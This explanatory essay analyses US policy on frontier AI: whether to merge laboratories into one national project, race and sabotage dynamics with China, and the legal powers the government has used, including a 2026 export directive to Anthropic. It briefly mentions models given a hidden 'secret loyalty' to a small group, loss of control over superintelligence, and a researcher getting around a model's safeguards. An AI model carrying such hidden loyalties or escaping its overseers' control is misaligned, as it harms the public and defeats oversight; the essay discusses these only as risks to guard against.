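A single project would have much more power than any one of several. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation would probably concentrate power, though they do not know how much.

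One reason to have several private projects is that competing laboratories can check one another. Suppose the head of a laboratory gave its models a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards the interests of a small group. Engineers at other laboratories would have the skill to discover it and a commercial reason to make it public. With only one project, far fewer independent people could find the bias.

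Competition also gives the public access to AI. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to one that didn't, so people get better tools sooner and at lower prices. A single project could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for its own use. The rest of society would then have weaker tools than the project and be less able to resist it.

Finally, a single project would probably be closer to the government. The president's attention is limited, so five projects would each keep more independence than one would. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a merger would make it easier for a small group to use AI to stage a coup, a danger they later studied at length. Even without a coup, they think concentrating power in a few people would be unfair and leave less room for different ways of living.

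The government might reduce these dangers by limiting the project to pre-training and safety tests, forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and making it share its models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold. A company in a competitive market sells access because it needs the revenue, whereas a powerful state project would share its models only as long as the government kept the rule.

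Private owners can concentrate power too. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what businesses such as Google and Meta would do with AI, but that market incentives turned their own laboratories into corporations that protect investors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could eventually include all private frontier projects. It concedes that this would concentrate power, but argues that "Power is already heavily concentrated."

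This reply is strongest if one company is going to win anyway. Competitors can check one another only while their models are roughly as good, and a laboratory that automated its own research might leave the rest far behind. Davidson and Hadshar propose making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing. Competition may therefore disperse power only if the government is willing to hold the leader back. If it is, a handful of companies is still safer than one project, because anyone trying to seize control would have to defeat or win over several organisations.

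Another reader objected that the distribution of power among people matters only if people keep control of AI. If they are likely to lose it, the quality of the first project to reach AGI matters more than the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and they admit they haven't modelled how to weigh that risk against the risk of dictatorship. They add that a higher figure would not settle the matter, since centralisation might make the race with China worse.

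### Information security

All else being equal, it would be harder to steal from a single project than from several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on security, and closer help from the government. But Davidson and Hadshar think the overall effect on theft is unclear, because a merger might lead foreign spies to try harder and start earlier, before the project had built its defences. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or require them to protect themselves.

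One project can even present more targets than several. Some weaknesses, such as separate computer networks, multiply with the number of projects, while others grow with the total number of people and buildings. Three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy might bribe. If the government merged them and expanded the result to 1,000 employees, the spy would have only one network to attack but more than three times as many people to bribe. One reader objected that a fair comparison would hold total resources fixed, in which case merging would usually reduce the number of targets. Hadshar and Davidson were assuming a merger that was part of a big push to beat China, with much new money and staff.

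Other readers thought security was a much stronger reason to centralise. They argued that if several companies have similar models, the group is only as secure as its weakest member. One gave a hypothetical example in which a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. If the spy had to divide their effort among three projects, the chance of success against each might fall to 33 per cent, but the chance of stealing from at least one would still be about 70 per cent.

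This example shows a tension in the case for several projects. Companies check one another best when their models are about equally good, but that is also when theft by a spy from the least secure company matters most. One author replied that this company does not have to match the security of a single project, as long as it is secure enough. The author expected that the government could protect two to five projects at the second-highest level of a common five-level security scale, and perhaps at the highest.

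A reader also disagreed with Davidson and Hadshar about what would tempt spies, and suggested comparing projects at the same level of ability rather than on the same date. A merged project might have a valuable model sooner, the reader argued, but an equally good model would be worth as much to a thief in any project, and a single project would guard it better. Davidson and Hadshar answered that the merger itself would persuade China that AGI was decisive, so China would try harder to steal the same model. Their more modest conclusion, that centralisation would do more to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, seems sound. But neither side has data on how often thieves would succeed, so the weakest-link objection remains serious.

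### Their verdict

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that no one should be sure it would be good. They could change their minds given, for example, proof that only a single project can be secure, a failure to regulate competing companies, or a convincing design for restraining a single project.

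They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes a compatible view. It suggests that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe, but warns that a careless or insecure central project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

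Davidson and Hadshar also reject the claim that a merger is coming anyway. They agree with Aschenbrenner that if a merger were inevitable, people should start working early on a good version of it. But they argue that rising costs point to fewer projects, not necessarily to just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also get what it needed through defence contracts and partnerships, without a merger.

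### Where the two cases conflict

Both groups of critics think a state can protect its interests without putting all frontier development into one project, and they value competition as a source of new ideas and a limit on power. They also rely on the government to make good rules and stick to them. If officials are too incompetent or self-interested to do that, private competition may go badly, but a state project under the same officials would go badly too.

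These writers disagree about what kind of technology AI is. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that brings victory simply by existing, and Tabarrok's comparison with electricity works best if AI becomes useful to armies only in combination with much else. Davidson and Hadshar think the leading project might gain a decisive advantage unless somebody prevents it. Their fear of a permanent dictatorship is much less convincing if AI is like electricity, but if it is justified, a government that only buys AI and taxes its makers is doing far too little.

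They would therefore write very different laws. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body approve the training of any significantly more capable model, whereas Thierer lists licensing and review among the things that would stop new companies from emerging. They also differ about openness. Chessen and Martell think that attempts to lock up knowledge of AGI will probably fail and hold the country back, but Davidson and Hadshar want stronger protection for model weights, however many companies hold them.

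## The case that a secret national programme provokes the race it is meant to win

Davidson and Hadshar thought that China might speed up if the United States merged its laboratories. Other critics base their whole argument on how rivals would react. They accept almost everything Aschenbrenner says about the power of superintelligence, but argue that if he is right, other states will do all they can to match an American project or stop it before it finishes.

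### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) work out which assumptions the argument for an American race to build superintelligence requires, and ask what else would be true if those assumptions held. They do not estimate how soon superintelligence might come or how likely people are to lose control of it.

The argument must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. AI capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and the jump would have to be large enough to defeat a nuclear power's ability to strike back. The argument also assumes that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If Chinese leaders did not understand what superintelligence could do, they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would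 have no rival to beat.

These assumptions imply a danger of war. Nuclear states avoid attacking one another because each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States might win a war against China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do it. If superintelligence threatened to remove China's ability to retaliate, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop an American project while they still could. They might attack data centres and chip factories with hacking or conventional weapons, and gamble that Washington would not respond with nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting. They add that Americans have given their rivals cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for example, has written of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union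 collapsed.

The United States could escape this danger if its rivals failed to notice what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. It could also escape if the project stayed secret, but Katzke and Futerman think that unlikely. Or China might decide not to attack because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which would leave the American project no spare months for safety work. Espionage makes the problem worse either way, because China keeps pace if its spies can get into the project and has more reason to attack if they can't.

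Losing control of the system would also be worse under these assumptions, because a system that could defeat the world's armies could defeat its owner's too. A sudden leap in ability would give engineers little time to check whether the methods that had controlled weaker systems still worked, and the race would draw people and chips away from that research.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a system could use it at home. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably destroy the liberal democracy its supporters want to defend, partly because the state would have built the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

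The step to war is the least certain part of this argument. Attacking a nuclear power makes sense only to leaders confident that superintelligence is close and will be decisive, and that the attack will work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. That would remove much of the reason both to attack and to race. The same paper warns that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

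### Which assumption decides the result

Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The numbers below are theirs. In each cell, the first is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

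| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

Neither can be certain what the other will do, so suppose Washington thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say treaty inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

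This result depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. If that value were 9, the United States would do better to hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent sure that China would too. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman can justify a low number because they assume that states want to survive rather than to dominate. A country that is already safe when both sides hold back gains little by defeating its rival, and risks war, loss of control and a coup by trying. But a government that valued safe dominance at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and a failed attempt at 0 would want to race alone if it thought its chance of success was better than even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he values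 winning at more than 2.

Even a government that cared only about survival might race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as ruinous as losing control. It races because racing carries a 10 per cent risk of ruin and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk. With these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman's claim that weak verification would be enough therefore depends on leaders thinking the race is very dangerous, and it fails if they trust their engineers to keep control.

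The table also shows each country as a single player. In the United States, companies are already building frontier models, and the government could let them continue without deciding to race.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but think it might keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and think this prospect can deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

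Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it is finished to make it fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that has already happened. A worried state would start with covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres, and might finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. The other side could back down at each step. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want the rivals to discuss where the limits lie, accept some inspection, and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

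Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A secret crash programme is almost the opposite of what they recommend. Chinese leaders could see the guards and sealed buildings that Aschenbrenner wants as preparations for a bid to dominate.

States have a record of sabotaging their rivals' programmes. Barnett and Scher, who think mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier AI is currently an easy target. Its data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

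The United States may also have a new office for such work. In autumn 2026 Politico reported that the Pentagon had set up a classified Technology Support Office to disrupt foreign military technology. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed the founding memorandum on 14 April, which merged two classified programmes dating from 2023. The office reportedly develops hacking tools, ways to interfere with supply chains, and ways to trick an adversary into installing faulty parts in its own weapons. It prepares tools and plans for other military and intelligence bodies rather than running operations. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the claims were "simply not true".

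TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency* includes malicious uses of AI among the threats the agency might counter. A Chinese official who believed the story could hardly rule out a plan to attack Chinese laboratories, though countering malicious uses of AI falls well short of that.

### Red lines and delays

Critics of MAIM have mostly attacked its red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A state might go from automated research to a decisive advantage before its rivals noticed. It could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more of the research to AI each month, so that no single step justified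 an attack. But an earlier line would catch ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure. Nobody knows precisely how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because automated research takes place inside a rival's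 computers and is harder to see than a power grid failure.

Another objection is that sabotage buys time and does little more. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Engineers who discover that someone has corrupted a model can go back to a saved copy. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. (Officials who described the Pentagon's reported office also spoke of buying time.)

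If the threat of delay isn't enough to deter a rival, a state has to threaten something worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence over racing, but they warn that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to stop a project, because it makes the rival spend money on defence, and a rival that ignores repeated warnings has revealed its intentions. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters little, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who the saboteur might be.

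The most general reply from defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That seems right, but it supports avoiding a race more than it supports relying on sabotage.

### The first nuclear race

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. They had held back their papers mainly to keep them from Germany. Flerov concluded from their silence that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

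Besides his letter, Moscow had a warning from British reports on the subject, which Soviet spies had already obtained. The Soviet Union began a small programme within a year, but Stalin turned it into a crash programme only in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Secrecy did not stop a rival from starting, though it may have kept the rival's effort small for three years. Supporters of a secret AI programme could fairly count this in their favour, since three years would be a very long lead in AI.

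The Americans were themselves reacting to a rival. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project were refugees who feared a Nazi bomb. But by mid-1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. They continued modest reactor research and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies did not know how far the Germans were from a weapon, and in February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant in Norway that supplied the German research with heavy water.

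Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of the year, after hearing that they had given up on one. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Rotblat later recalled that the reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory tested its bomb in July.

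A government that starts an AI project to beat China might likewise find that China was far behind, and continue anyway. By then the project would have its own staff and budget, and officials could find another use for what it built.

The nuclear record gives less support to the prediction that rivals will attack. The Soviet Union did not bomb American nuclear plants in the four years when only the United States had the weapon. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A Chinese attack on an American data centre would be much riskier. Deniable sabotage seems more likely than an air raid, unless China's leaders came to believe that superintelligence would leave them far more helpless than the bomb had left Stalin.

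### What would give a secret programme away

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide, because rivals could watch its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. A very large data centre needs a very large power supply, and satellites can detect both the construction and the heat. Only a few factories make the best chips, so if a government suddenly took a large share of their output, other customers would run short.

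If a few hundred well-known researchers moved to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner expects, their absence would be another clue, because friends, former colleagues and recruiters would notice it. Flerov's method might work less well now, though. Silence was strange in 1942 because physicists normally published their results. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have changed jobs.

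The commercial boom also makes a secret project easier to hide. Companies are building enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and a government could train its model in one of them instead of building its own. Katzke and Futerman concede that hiding a project would become easier if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed.

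Finding a project is also easier than judging how far it has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although DeepSeek had not been trying to hide its work.

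A government watching from abroad can therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of the essay's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Washington sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In another, the analysts miss an important new model design, and China builds superintelligence before anyone reacts. Espionage might reduce both risks, but AI Frontiers points out that a spy who can report how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal what it has learned.

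This weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim about secrecy in one way but strengthens their case in another. A government might well hide its project's progress even if it could not hide the project's existence. Its rivals would then have reason to fear the project but too little information to be reassured. A rival government that thinks it may be months from permanent defeat has a strong reason to act before it is sure how far the project has got.

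### What China is doing

The Chinese state has set broad goals for AI for about a decade, through the industrial plan Made in China 2025, issued in 2015, and a national AI plan in 2017. American laboratories openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, whereas AI Frontiers finds that China's leading laboratories speak of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. It adds that the leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks. The state could therefore quickly take over the direction of their work, much as Aschenbrenner wants Washington to do.

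The public evidence does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI, and in October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of their best models, which would make little sense in a secret race.

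None of this rules out a classified Chinese project alongside the public ones. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, so American intelligence might miss it. The Allies were similarly uncertain about Germany in 1942, and it was reasonable to fear the worst in the middle of a world war. But if Chan is right, the United States, unlike the Allies, is choosing whether to provoke a rival that might otherwise hold back. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, it should then hold back itself and make sure China can see that it has. An American crash programme would give Chinese leaders the best evidence so far that they should start their own.

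### An international or allied project

Countries could avoid a contest between national programmes by sharing a single one. Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and other countries, mostly its allies, founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members held shares and voted in proportion to them, and the United States began with more than half. The United States kept the leading role, but the other members got a share of the profits and a say in decisions, so they had less reason to build a competing system.

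The comparison fails at an important point, because a satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end and the United States could not have had a worldwide network without partners, whereas a superintelligent system would work for one country alone. For now, the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make the best chips, so its allies could ask for a share of control in return. They would need a written agreement while the United States still depended on them.

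The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991, and an AI project modelled on it would probably leave out China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an American-led partnership that has the same difficulty. The partnership might stop the allies from racing one another and make it harder for a single president to misuse the system. But if Chinese leaders fear that superintelligence will neutralise their nuclear deterrent, giving Britain and Japan votes will not reassure them. If China did join, the other members would have to trust it with technology that most of them had built the project to keep out of Chinese hands.

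### A negotiated halt

Barnett and Scher would rather have states agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to favour a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and explain why they think such a treaty could work when most attempts at arms control fail.

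Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but the more they see, the more they learn about its other weapons. This problem is worst for a technology that is used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would fail for this reason, but they think one on superintelligence could succeed, because nobody depends on superintelligence yet and training it would take the largest data centres. Inspectors could concentrate on those, and governments could keep their military AI in other buildings.

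But companies also use the largest data centres to train general models for ordinary customers, and each new model improves at programming, science and hacking together. A treaty would have to define which models count as steps towards superintelligence, and MAIM's red lines have the same problem. MIRI would set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors could check these limits far more easily, but the limits would also delay useful AI that had nothing to do with weapons.

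The two sides would also have to decide how to respond if one of them cheated. Katzke and Futerman think fear of a renewed race might be enough to keep both countries to the treaty with little enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to stop at all unless each could detect a violation and end it. In their view, a halt would still depend on the threat of sabotage, but the two governments would at least have agreed in advance on what would provoke it.

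## The powers a government can use, and how far it has used them

The US government would need power over companies it does not own, either to run a crash programme or to honour a treaty against one. In 2024 researchers at Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies AI risk, predicted that it would gain this power gradually. They called the process soft nationalisation, in which the government uses law, contracts and pressure to increase its control over private AI companies without taking ownership of them.

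The researchers thought the government was unlikely to merge or buy the industry. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had tied their AI laboratories closely to the rest of their business, so a takeover would be enormously expensive and shareholders would fight it in court. Many American policymakers also believe that private competition is the reason their country leads. Officials could probably get what they wanted more cheaply. The researchers listed 13 kinds of measure that a government could tighten in stages. Oversight, for example, might begin with reports on a company's work and end with officials stationed permanently inside the laboratory. They expected the government to add measures as new dangers caused alarm, and to turn to outright ownership only as a last resort.

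One reader objected that governments regulate most industries without anyone calling it nationalisation, even soft nationalisation. The researchers agreed that some of their measures were too weak to be called that. A better test is how many of a company's main decisions officials make, such as what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill government orders before others, direct scarce materials to particular uses, and pay firms to expand production. The Commerce Department can also use it to make companies answer questions about their industry. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general-purpose economic tool. In October 2026 the Trump administration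 planned to use it to increase petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on the training of the most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Hegseth later threatened to use the act against Anthropic, but blacklisted the company instead.

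The act would probably give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a model that a company already sells, or for time in the company's data centres. It is much less clear that the Pentagon could make a company train a new model or remove a model's safeguards, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply.

The act also no longer lets the president take property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the act would therefore need new legislation.

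Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and those provisions lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, although a few other provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap bill that included a further extension. Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, and it extends various expiring powers until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. Those powers probably include the ones in the Defense Production Act, in which case most of the act will lapse that day unless Congress acts again.

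### Secrecy orders and the "born secret" rule

A president can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. This power does not cover work a private laboratory does for itself, so the state needs another power to keep that work secret.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency believes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. But the act applies only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, and AI companies keep many training methods as trade secrets. The public might not know if an order covered an AI method.

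The rule for nuclear weapons is much broader. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government file. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The magazine published the article.

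If an AI model worked out a bomb design from public sources, as Morland did, the rule would presumably cover its answer. No similar rule covers AI research itself. Congress could write one, but it would have to separate dangerous knowledge about AI from the mathematics that thousands of researchers use for ordinary products. Such a rule would also raise the constitutional question that the 1979 case left open.

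### Seizure, contracts and shares

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Congress had not given him that power, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to grant it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

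This precedent would be an obstacle to a president who tried to seize OpenAI by decree. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fairly, whereas Ackerman wants them to get nothing. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. Its drafters had mines and factories in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers AI models. No president has tried to use it against an AI company.

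Contracts are legally simpler because a government can set conditions on what it buys. A company can refuse the conditions and lose the sale. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a company that refuses can lose much more than one contract, but the Pentagon did not gain the right to decide what Anthropic trained.

The government can also become a shareholder. In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy a large stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, and the next month the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. An ordinary minority stake brings little control, but a golden share, such as the one Trump obtained in U.S. Steel, carries a veto over certain decisions. A golden share in an AI laboratory could let officials block the release of a model without a licensing law. As of December 2026 the government had announced no stake in OpenAI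 or Anthropic, and Sanders's plan for a public fund was still a proposal.

### Export controls

Export controls have given the government more influence over AI than any of these powers. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used them to keep the best chips from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

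The department can also act without a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Nvidia received such letters about its chip sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not publish the letters and that they often precede broader, public restrictions.

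These controls also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But the controls do not apply to domestic sales to Americans.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump began his second term by promising to free AI from government constraints. His administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. On 5 May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it examine theirs before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements earlier. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that CAISI had already completed more than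 40 evaluations, but an outside analyst told Gold that it had far less staff and computing power than the big companies. Laboratories also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3(a), agencies must develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

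Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. News reports have often described the period instead as a review before public release.

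Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing of new models. However, it does not forbid licensing under another law, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

### The directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the danger.

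Officials had learned from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, that one of its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, said that this could make the model a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said the researcher had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and concludes that the facts are murky.

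The legal basis is clearer because Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Mayer Brown explains that the department cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

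Section 744.22(b) is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything, because the weights stay on its servers when a customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside the export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

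The government could reply that access to a model is an export because foreign companies can use its answers to train a copy. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on exports to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make finished software controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model from its answers should make access to it an export.

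The government has a better argument for narrower controls. The weights could well count as technology, so the department could probably stop Anthropic from giving them to foreign employees. Rozenshtein says some of the models' answers might count too, if they contained information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. But the letter covered the models as a whole and identified no such answers. Its legal basis therefore looks plausible for restricting access to the weights but weak for the other restrictions.

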